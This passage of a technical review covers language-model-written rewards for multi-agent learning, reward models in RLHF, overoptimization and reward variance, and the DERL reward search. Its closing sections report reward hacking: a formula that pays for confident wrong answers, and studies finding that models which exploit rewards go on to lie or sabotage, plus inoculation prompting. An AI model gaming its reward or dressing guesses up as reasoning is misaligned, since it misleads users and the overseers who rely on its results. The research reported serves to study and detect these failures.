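| Spread, QMIX | 24.0 | 34.6 | 34.0 | 48.0 |
| Reference, MAPPO | 23.0 | 24.0 | 36.0 | 36.0 |
| Reference, VDN | 23.0 | 38.0 | – | 83.0 |
| Reference, QMIX | 29.0 | 31.1 | 40.1 | 40.1 |

The new rewards helped MAPPO in Spread but slightly hurt VDN. Wei and colleagues suggest that the rewards may have conflicted with VDN's own way of dividing credit. But in Reference, VDN gained more than the other two algorithms did, so the effect also depends on the task.

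The headline result, a 211% improvement with MAPPO in Spread, came from the new observations. In four of the five rows with complete figures, adding the new rewards to the new observations made no difference. The paper doesn't report how much results varied between training seeds, so the smaller differences in the table may be noise.

One evolved reward program for Reference includes a term the task doesn't need. It gives an agent 15 when its partner is very close to the target, which fits the task. But it also gives 3 when the two agents are close together and subtracts 2 when they are far apart. If the targets are far apart, a pair that does everything right still loses 2.

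### Rewarding each agent's own move

A language model can also judge agents' moves without writing a reward program. In *Speaking the Language of Teamwork*, Lin, Shi and colleagues (2025) did this in a world where two agents must each press a switch to unlock a door. If one agent moves towards its switch while the other moves away from its own, the team's position is neither clearly better nor clearly worse, so judging the whole team gives neither agent a useful signal. The researchers therefore asked the language model to judge each agent's move separately. They then trained a network to give each agent a score that fitted these judgements, and each agent's reward was the change in its score from one step to the next, as in Ackley and Littman's simulated world.

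With judgements from GPT-4o, the agents reached the best possible return within 250,000 steps and learned faster than agents with hand-written rewards for pressing switches. This result comes from three training seeds. With judgements from a small version of Llama 3.1, the agents failed to learn a useful policy. Repeating each judgement can reduce errors. In a simulation where 80% of judgements were correct, four judgements of each move were enough for the agents to reach the best return.

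### One reward for thirty robots

In *LAMARL* (Zhu, Zhou and colleagues, 2025), a language model wrote the reward once, before training, with no outer loop. The task was for 30 simulated robots to spread out evenly inside the shape of a letter. At each step, a robot gets 1 if it is inside the shape, is clear of its neighbours and has finished exploring the free space nearby, and 0 otherwise. The same program computes each robot's reward from that robot's own surroundings, so the method doesn't need to divide a team total among 30 learners.

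The language model also wrote a simple policy that pulls robots into the shape, pushes them away from their neighbours and matches their speeds. During training, each robot's policy maximises

Q − α(a − a_prior)²

where Q is the estimated value of its action a, and a_prior is the action that the simple policy would take. The second term penalises the robot for departing from that policy.

Averaged over 26 letters, LAMARL's robots covered 58.4% of the shape, compared with 56.3% for robots trained on a hand-written reward and 58.2% for a hand-designed controller that doesn't learn. But the robots with the hand-written reward trained without the simple policy, so LAMARL's gain over them can't be credited to the generated reward. When LAMARL was trained without the simple policy, the robots' spacing for the letter R took 1,360 episodes to settle instead of 720, and was less even. For L and T,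 the robots still collided after 4,000 episodes.

The simple policy made learning about 1.9 times as fast on average, an improvement of 86%. Zhu and colleagues give the improvement in sample efficiency as 185.9%, but that figure is a ratio of training times, calculated for R as 1,360/720 = 188.9%.

The prompt also contained a lot of human help, including a series of guiding questions and ready-made functions. With it, the language model wrote a correct policy and reward in 68.5% of 200 attempts. Without the ready-made functions, it succeeded in 2.5%.

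The trained policies also worked on eight real robots, which formed letters without colliding. *A MARL Centered Reference Architecture for Large Language Model Augmentation* (2026) counts LAMARL among the few systems in its review that combine language models with multi-agent learning and have run on hardware.

### Larger teams and unfamiliar partners

LAMARL shows that a generated reward can be used with dozens of learners when each learner's contribution is visible in its immediate surroundings. The other experiments described here had between two and five agents. *Stop Wandering, Find the Keys* (2024) covers ten StarCraft maps with different numbers of agents, but its language model identifies important states for the agents to explore rather than searching over reward programs.

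Urgun and Gungor's diagnostics would also be harder to interpret in a large team. If 30 robots work in 15 pairs, with perfect coupling within each pair and none between pairs, the average coupling over all 435 possible pairs is 15/435, or about 0.03, even though every robot is perfectly coordinated with its partner.

None of the four studies tested its agents with unfamiliar partners, such as agents trained under a different reward. Testing the Overcooked agents this way would have needed no further training, because the search had already trained up to eight pairs per layout. Combining the first cook from one pair with the second cook from another would give up to 56 new teams per layout.

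Agents might fail such a test with a new partner even if their reward was well designed. Gessler, Ellis and colleagues (2025), in *OvercookedV2*, found that agents in the original game fail with new partners largely because they meet situations they never saw in training. They consider the original game unsuitable for testing coordination with new partners and built a new version for that purpose.

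A reward can also contain an assumption about the partner. Lin and colleagues prompted their language model to write rewards on the assumption that the teammate would always take the best action for the team. This stops agents from hesitating or covering for a lazy teammate while both learn. But if the partner never goes to its switch, the same reward could encourage an agent to wait when it should press both switches itself.

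### Stating objectives in language

In *The End of Reward Engineering* (January 2026), Su, Sun and Yu argue that hand-written rewards for teams are becoming obsolete. They propose that people state objectives in ordinary language and let a language model turn them into rewards. In their view, numerical rewards leave out much of what people mean by a phrase such as "collaborate efficiently", while a language model encodes what efficient collaboration looks like in many settings. They add that the same sentence could apply to two robots or twenty, that the model could revise the rewards as the agents' behaviour changed, and that people without programming experience could read and approve the objective.

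The agents in this proposal would still learn from numbers, though, and those numbers have to be chosen. One of the paper's examples is "minimize collisions while maximizing throughput". Suppose one policy moves 100 parcels with four collisions and another moves 90 with one. If the reward subtracts three parcels for each collision, the first policy wins by 88 to 87. If it subtracts four, the second wins by 86 to 84. The example doesn't specify the penalty, so the language model would decide which policy is better when it wrote the reward. *Balancing Act* (2024) leaves that decision to the user. A language model writes candidate rewards for sharing out limited resources, and a social welfare formula selected by the user determines which one is used.

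The experiments with teams support the claim that language models can write useful rewards for intermediate steps, which is tedious work for an engineer. This is a narrower claim than Su and colleagues make. Urgun and Gungor still needed a numerical team return to choose between programs, and Zhu and colleagues supplied much of the task knowledge themselves. In *LERO*, rewards written in the same way helped some learners and not others, so a clear task description is not enough to produce a reward that suits the learner.

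Su and colleagues describe a second approach, in which the agents are language models that coordinate by talking. Training such agents again raises the problem of dividing credit. *Counterfactual Credit Policy Optimization for Multi-Agent Collaboration* (2026) trains pairs of language models on mathematical problems and warns that a shared final reward can encourage one model to free-ride. One of its remedies resembles the difference reward. Assigning credit explicitly often improved the results, though the gains varied between models and datasets. *LangMARL* (Yao, Da and colleagues, 2026) also identifies credit assignment as a main obstacle for language-model agents that learn to coordinate.

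*The End of Reward Engineering* reports no new experiments, and its authors acknowledge that direct demonstrations with several agents are limited. They propose five studies, including one that would compare generated and hand-written rewards for teams of 2 to 50 agents under three learning algorithms. They say the change they predict would be premature for teams if generated rewards consistently did worse than hand-written ones, even after refinement.

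## 2022 to 2026: Judging a language model's reward by what it teaches

Language models also learn from rewards themselves. After a model has learned to predict text, its developers usually train it further by reinforcement learning: the model writes answers to many prompts, and a reward scores each answer. For a maths problem, a program can compare the answer with the known one and give 1 or 0. Nobody can write such a checker for most other requests, so developers collect people's choices between pairs of answers and train a second network, the reward model, to predict them. If the reward model gives two answers the scores r₁ and r₂, its predicted probability that people prefer the first is

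exp(r₁) ÷ [exp(r₁) + exp(r₂)]

Scores of 2 and 1, for example, mean a 73% chance that people prefer the first answer. The language model then learns to maximise

average score − λ × KL

where KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far its answers have moved from those it gave before this training, and λ sets the penalty for moving. The whole procedure goes by the name of reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF.

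### Accuracy as the first yardstick

*RewardBench* (2024) tests reward models on prompts that each come with a preferred answer and a rejected one. A reward model's accuracy is the share of prompts for which it scores the preferred answer higher. The test takes little compute because it requires no training. Its rationale is that a reward that ranks answers as people do should lead a language model towards answers people like.

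But accuracy measures how well a reward evaluates finished answers, while RLHF uses the reward to guide training. Later in 2024, *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* reported that among the top reward models, higher RewardBench scores correlated with worse results after training.

### How far a model can follow an imperfect reward

One reason is that training pushes a language model towards answers on which the reward model is wrong. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured this effect in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Human judgements would have cost too much, so they used a large "gold" reward model to label 100,000 pairs of answers. They trained smaller proxy reward models on these labels, then optimised a language model against a proxy and tracked the score the gold model gave its answers.

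They used both reinforcement learning and best-of-n sampling, in which the language model writes n answers and keeps the one with the highest proxy score. Either way, the gold score first rose and then fell. For best-of-n it followed the curve

R = d(α − βd), where d = √KL and KL = ln n − (n − 1)/n

with α and β depending on the proxy. Take α = 1 and β = 0.25. The best of 147 answers has a KL of 4, so d is 2 and the gold score is 1. The best of 22,000 has a KL of 9 and a gold score of only 0.75. Gao and colleagues chose the form of this curve using data for up to 1,000 answers, and it then predicted the results for up to 60,000.

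Noise explains part of the gap between the two scores. The answer with the highest proxy score, like the winner of a reward search, probably scored that high partly because of error. If errors and true quality are independent, normally distributed and equally variable, each extra point of proxy score adds half a point of gold score on average. The gold score would then keep rising, so something else must explain its fall.

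Proxies trained on more comparisons were more robust, and those trained on fewer than about 2,000 did little better than chance. Gao and colleagues also found weak evidence that proxies with equal error on held-out comparisons are equally robust, which gives some support to tests like RewardBench. A larger language model gained less from the training, but its gold score peaked at almost the same KL. In the simulations by Pan and colleagues, by contrast, larger networks often exploited flawed rewards more. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) notes that the 2022 study varied the amount of preference data but found no explicit law for its effect.

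### A perfectly accurate reward can teach slowly

A reward can also fail even if it ranks every answer correctly. Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, show that learning speed depends on reward variance, which is how much the reward varies over the answers a particular language model is likely to give. Accuracy depends only on the order of the answers, so a perfectly accurate reward can still have low variance if it scores those answers close together.

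Suppose a model can give just two answers, a good one with probability p and a bad one otherwise, and the good answer earns Δ more. Then

reward variance = p(1 − p)Δ²

If p = 1/(1 + e^(−θ)), as for the paid recipient in the earlier example, a learning step of size 1 adds p(1 − p)Δ to θ. The table shows how long the model takes to reach p = 0.9.

| Reward for good and bad answer | p at the start | Accuracy | Reward variance | Steps to p = 0.9 |
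|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 and 0.1 | 0.5 | 100% | 0.16 | 17 |
| 0.51 and 0.49 | 0.5 | 100% | 0.0001 | About 660 |
| 0.9 and 0.1 | 0.01 | 100% | 0.006 | About 150 |

The first two rows differ only in the reward, and the first and third only in the model. By accuracy, all three are perfect.

With two answers, a designer could fix the second row by multiplying the reward by 40. Normalising the scale is common, and Razin and colleagues did it in their experiments. It may not help when there are many possible answers, because most of the reward's range can be taken up by answers the model almost never gives. For example, a reward of −1 for gibberish does not separate two sensible answers at 0.51 and 0.49.

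Razin and colleagues prove that the time needed to raise the true reward by a fixed amount grows at least as fast as the average variance to the power −1/3. If the variance is a thousand times smaller, the minimum time is ten times longer. They also prove that a model can learn quickly from a very inaccurate reward. Suppose a reward puts the best of ten answers far above the rest and ranks the other nine in reverse. It orders only 9 of the 45 pairs correctly, but a model that sometimes gives the best answer will learn to give it more often.

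A third theorem shows that different models need different rewards. Suppose two answers are equally good, and one reward gives credit only for the first while another gives credit only for the second. A model that gives the first answer 20% of the time and the second almost never can learn from the first reward but hardly at all from the second. For a model with these probabilities reversed, the second reward is better. The last two theorems assume exact gradients and a model that stores a separate number for every answer, so they don't apply directly to real language models.

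In their experiments, Razin and colleagues treated an existing reward model as the true reward and trained Pythia-2.8B, a small open language model, on several imperfect copies of it. They also made a version that kept the true ranking of answers but put their rewards closer together. This version was 100% accurate, but training on it raised the true reward much more slowly than training on copies that were about 60 to 66% accurate on the model's own answers. For the first couple of passes through the data, an imperfect copy even worked better than the true reward itself. Over longer training, the gains from the copies levelled off sooner and could reverse.

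After one pass, the increase in true reward correlated at 0.83 with variance, −0.28 with accuracy on the model's own answers, and 0.94 with an average of variance and accuracy. These figures come from a handful of rewards, and the squeezed reward, which was built to be accurate and slow, lowers the correlation with accuracy.

In a second experiment, they trained several Pythia and Llama language models on four public reward models, and the best reward model differed from one language model to another. The reward model with the lowest RewardBench score, 65.4, had the highest variance for every language model. Training on it therefore raised its own reward the most, but it was too inaccurate to raise the true reward the most.

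Best-of-n sampling uses only the ranking of answers, so a perfectly accurate reward model is always optimal for it. A developer can therefore rely on accuracy more when choosing a reward model to filter answers than when choosing one to train a model.

### Benchmarks compared with training results

Newer benchmarks check whether their scores predict such results. Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025) made the test harder in *RewardBench 2* by asking a reward model to pick one correct answer out of four, mostly for prompts not used in earlier tests. They report that its scores correlate strongly with best-of-n results. The scores were also a useful signal for reinforcement learning, but results could fall sharply when the reward model and the language model came from different model families. Choosing the top-scoring reward model therefore does not guarantee a good result.

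*Personalized RewardBench* (Ma, Gao and colleagues, April 2026) applies a similar check to rewards that should reflect one user's wishes. Each of 2,830 test items pairs an answer that meets the user's stated criteria with one written to avoid them. The best reward model picked the right answer 75.94% of the time in its strongest subject area. The benchmark's scores correlated more closely than those of earlier benchmarks with results after both best-of-n sampling and reinforcement learning.

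Some of that advantage may come from the design, because the same kind of personal criteria also determined the trained models' scores. The paired answers are also not quite equal in general quality. In one subject area, human raters gave the preferred answers 4.97 out of 5 for helpfulness and the rejected ones 4.30. This matters because the reward models never saw the user's profile in the main test, so they could beat chance only by using general clues.

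### Training the model that proposes rewards

A more direct approach is to train language models on each candidate reward and score the reward by how well they do. Cheng, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Differentiable Evolutionary Reinforcement Learning*, later retitled *Dual-Evolving Reinforcement Learning for Automated Reward Design*, built a search of this kind, DERL. In Eureka, the model that wrote the rewards stayed the same and only its prompt changed. In DERL, the proposer is itself trained:

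1. A small language model with half a billion parameters writes eight reward formulas.
2. Each formula trains a separate copy of an inner language model.
3. Each copy's success rate on held-out validation tasks becomes its formula's score. A formula that doesn't run scores 0.
4. Reinforcement learning makes the proposer more likely to write formulas that scored above the average of the eight.

The proposer treats the inner model's learning as a black box and learns from the eight scores. Unlike LIO, it does not differentiate through that learning, despite what the first title suggests.

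Every formula uses arithmetic to combine four building blocks. For tasks with many steps, the first block is 1 if the agent completes the task, and the other three are its average step scores in the first, middle and last third of the attempt. A step scores well if the action matches the label the agent gave it, such as "exploration" or "planning". If six steps score 1, 0, 1, 1, 0 and 0, the three averages are 0.5, 1 and 0. For maths, the blocks check whether the answer is correct, whether it is in the required box, whether the text contains markers such as "Step 1", and whether the correct answer appears anywhere.

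Cheng and colleagues tested DERL on ALFWorld, a simulation of household tasks, and ScienceWorld, which covers school science. The inner model was Qwen2.5-1.5B. GiGPO, which assigns credit more finely, and RLVMR, which uses designed rewards for reasoning steps, are earlier training methods. The table gives success rates in per cent for familiar tasks, familiar task types with new details, and new task types.

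| Tasks | Reward for success only | Average of the four blocks | GiGPO | RLVMR | DERL, one reward | DERL, sequence of rewards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld, familiar | 76.6 | 88.1 | 86.7 | 89.1 | 91.0 | 91.8 |
| ALFWorld, new details | 71.1 | 85.4 | 83.2 | 87.9 | 89.1 | 88.3 |
| ALFWorld, new types | 29.7 | 30.5 | 48.0 | 56.3 | 65.0 | 76.4 |
| ScienceWorld, familiar | 21.1 | 37.9 | 25.8 | 46.9 | 47.7 | 98.2 |
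| ScienceWorld, new details | 13.7 | 31.3 | 15.2 | 34.4 | 43.0 | 95.3 |
| ScienceWorld, new types | 10.9 | 18.0 | 4.7 | 26.5 | 30.1 | 31.3 |

In the one-reward version, the inner models start afresh in every round. In the other version, each round continues from the previous round's best inner model, as in population-based training. Cheng and colleagues got the results in the last column by training a new model on the same sequence of rewards, a check that the Capture the Flag experiments lacked. An earlier version of the paper reports the same figures without describing this step. In ScienceWorld, the sequence roughly doubled success on familiar types of task but barely changed it on new types.

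On maths, with Qwen2.5-3B trained on problems from both GSM8K (school level) and MATH (competition level), the gains were smaller:

| Reward | GSM8K | MATH |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answer only | 82.6% | 58.8% |
| Correct answer and format | 86.4% | 55.9% |
| Average of the four blocks | 86.5% | 55.8% |
| DERL, one reward | 87.0% | 60.2% |
| DERL, sequence of rewards | 87.6% | 60.2% |

When the training problems came from MATH alone, the correct-answer-and-format reward beat the one-reward version of DERL on GSM8K, by 83.9% to 83.2%.

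### The cost, and what the proposer learns

The one-reward version needs 40 to 128 inner training runs. On ALFWorld, it takes about ten rounds of eight runs, each making 40 passes through the data, which adds up to 32 times the training of the final model. One round takes about 7 × 10¹⁹ arithmetic operations on ALFWorld and 1.9 × 10²⁰ on ScienceWorld. The sequence version needs less training, about eight full runs plus the final one.

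The fairest test of the method therefore gives other searches the same inner training. Cheng and colleagues did this on GSM8K with a smaller inner model and seven rounds. The final model scored 79.2% with the trained proposer, 77.2% when GPT-4o wrote the formulas in Eureka's style, and 76.5% when the small proposer was left untrained. Rewarding correct answers alone gave 75.8%. Training the proposer therefore raised the score two to three points above the other searches, and the result was the same with four formulas per round instead of eight.

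In one published ALFWorld run, the proposer appears to have mostly learned to stop writing formulas that fail. The average validation score rose from 0.44 in the first round to 0.87 in the fourth, but four of the eight first-round formulas already averaged 0.88. Of the other four, three scored 0 and one scored 0.02.

It had much less information for choosing among the formulas that work. The same formula scored 0.859 in the second round and 0.898 in the fourth, a gap of more than half the range of all the fourth round's scores. Cheng and colleagues also say the scores separate failures from successes better than they rank the successes.

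### When the reward contributes little

A gain on maths problems can also be a poor guide to the quality of the reward. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of faulty automatic checkers, describes experiments in which random rewards raised the score of Qwen2.5-Math-7B on MATH-500, a subset of MATH, by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 for correct rewards. Llama and OLMo2 models improved little under random rewards or got worse, and most of the gain disappeared on AIME 2025, a newer set of problems.

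One explanation is that the model had seen the problems before. Given the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem, it could complete 54.6% of them, compared with 3.8% for a Llama model. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) proposes that training on such rewards activates memorised answers. Other researchers point to the strength of the model, or to a bias in the training algorithm that reinforces the model's existing tendencies. Researchers have not yet settled on an explanation.

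*Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) isolates the effect of the model being trained. It trains two versions of OLMo-2, one of which had already seen 5 billion more tokens of text, on the same stored answers with the same random rewards. The outcomes differed, and since the data were identical, the difference must come from the models.

All of DERL's inner models belong to the Qwen2.5 family. Its comparisons between rewards are still informative, because every reward was tested with the same inner model. But they can't show whether a winning formula would help a Llama model, and the theorem on different starting models gives a reason to doubt that it would.

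### The incentives in a winning formula

One formula that DERL found for household tasks is

completed + (first third × middle third)/2 − (last third)/3

An agent that fails can receive at most 0.5, and one that succeeds receives at least 0.67, so success always earns a higher reward than failure. But among successful agents, the formula subtracts up to a third of a point for well-labelled steps near the end. This might stop agents from prolonging a task, or it might be an accident that remained because it didn't lower validation success. The search results can't show which, since the search scores only whether the agent finishes.

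A reward formula for maths gives 1 for a correct answer, 0.5 for putting an answer in a box, and 0.1 each for step markers and for the correct answer appearing anywhere. A wrong answer in a box with "Step 1" written above it therefore earns 0.6. Correct answers still earn more, but when a model can't solve a problem, it is rewarded for presenting a confident guess as worked reasoning. Validation accuracy counts both that guess and an honest "I don't know" as wrong. Cheng and colleagues themselves warn that generated rewards can contain unintended incentives.

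### Reward hacking followed by wider misbehaviour

The effects of such an incentive can spread beyond the task. In November 2025 the AI company Anthropic reported that when a model learned to exploit rewards in production training, it also began to misbehave in other ways. *Shallow Beliefs* (September 2026), a separate study, found the same pattern. Scores for misalignment, meaning behaviour that conflicts with what the developers intend, rose clearly when models began to exploit their reward, and models that never learned to do so showed no such rise.

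The study also found that the effect depended on the training prompt as well as the reward. Some models trained with prompts that presented the exploits as acceptable, a technique called inoculation prompting. Their misalignment scores were close to those of models that had never learned to exploit the reward. A search that tests rewards under one training prompt may therefore misjudge their effects under another.

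Questioning a model about its beliefs is no substitute for observing its behaviour. The researchers also trained a model on artificial documents so that it would regard exploits as compatible with good behaviour. The model expressed this belief when asked directly and defended it in debates, but the researchers found that the documents did not protect it from misalignment.

To detect this problem, an outer score would need at least two additions. The first is a check on the task result that the reward doesn't use, such as hidden tests for code, to show when reward and real success diverge. The second is a set of tests for behaviour such as lying or sabotage, unrelated to the training task and run before and after training. This set has to be large, because if a model misbehaves in 1% of conversations, 100 test conversations will miss it completely 37% of the time, and 300 will miss it 5%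 of the time. Every candidate should also have to meet a limit on such behaviour, because in a weighted sum a few points of accuracy could offset more lying.

According to *Checking the Checkers*, a model too weak to produce an exploit can't learn it, and a Llama model resisted reward hacking even after priming, while Qwen models of similar size did not. Searching with small or resistant inner models therefore carries the same risk as in Pan and colleagues' simulations.

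None of the studies of language-model training described here selects rewards by their results across several models or by their side effects outside the task. Testing for side effects would take less extra compute than testing across models. In DERL, an inner model takes hours to train on maths but only minutes to evaluate, so more tests would add little to the total compute, while repeating the search with a second inner model of the same size would roughly double it.
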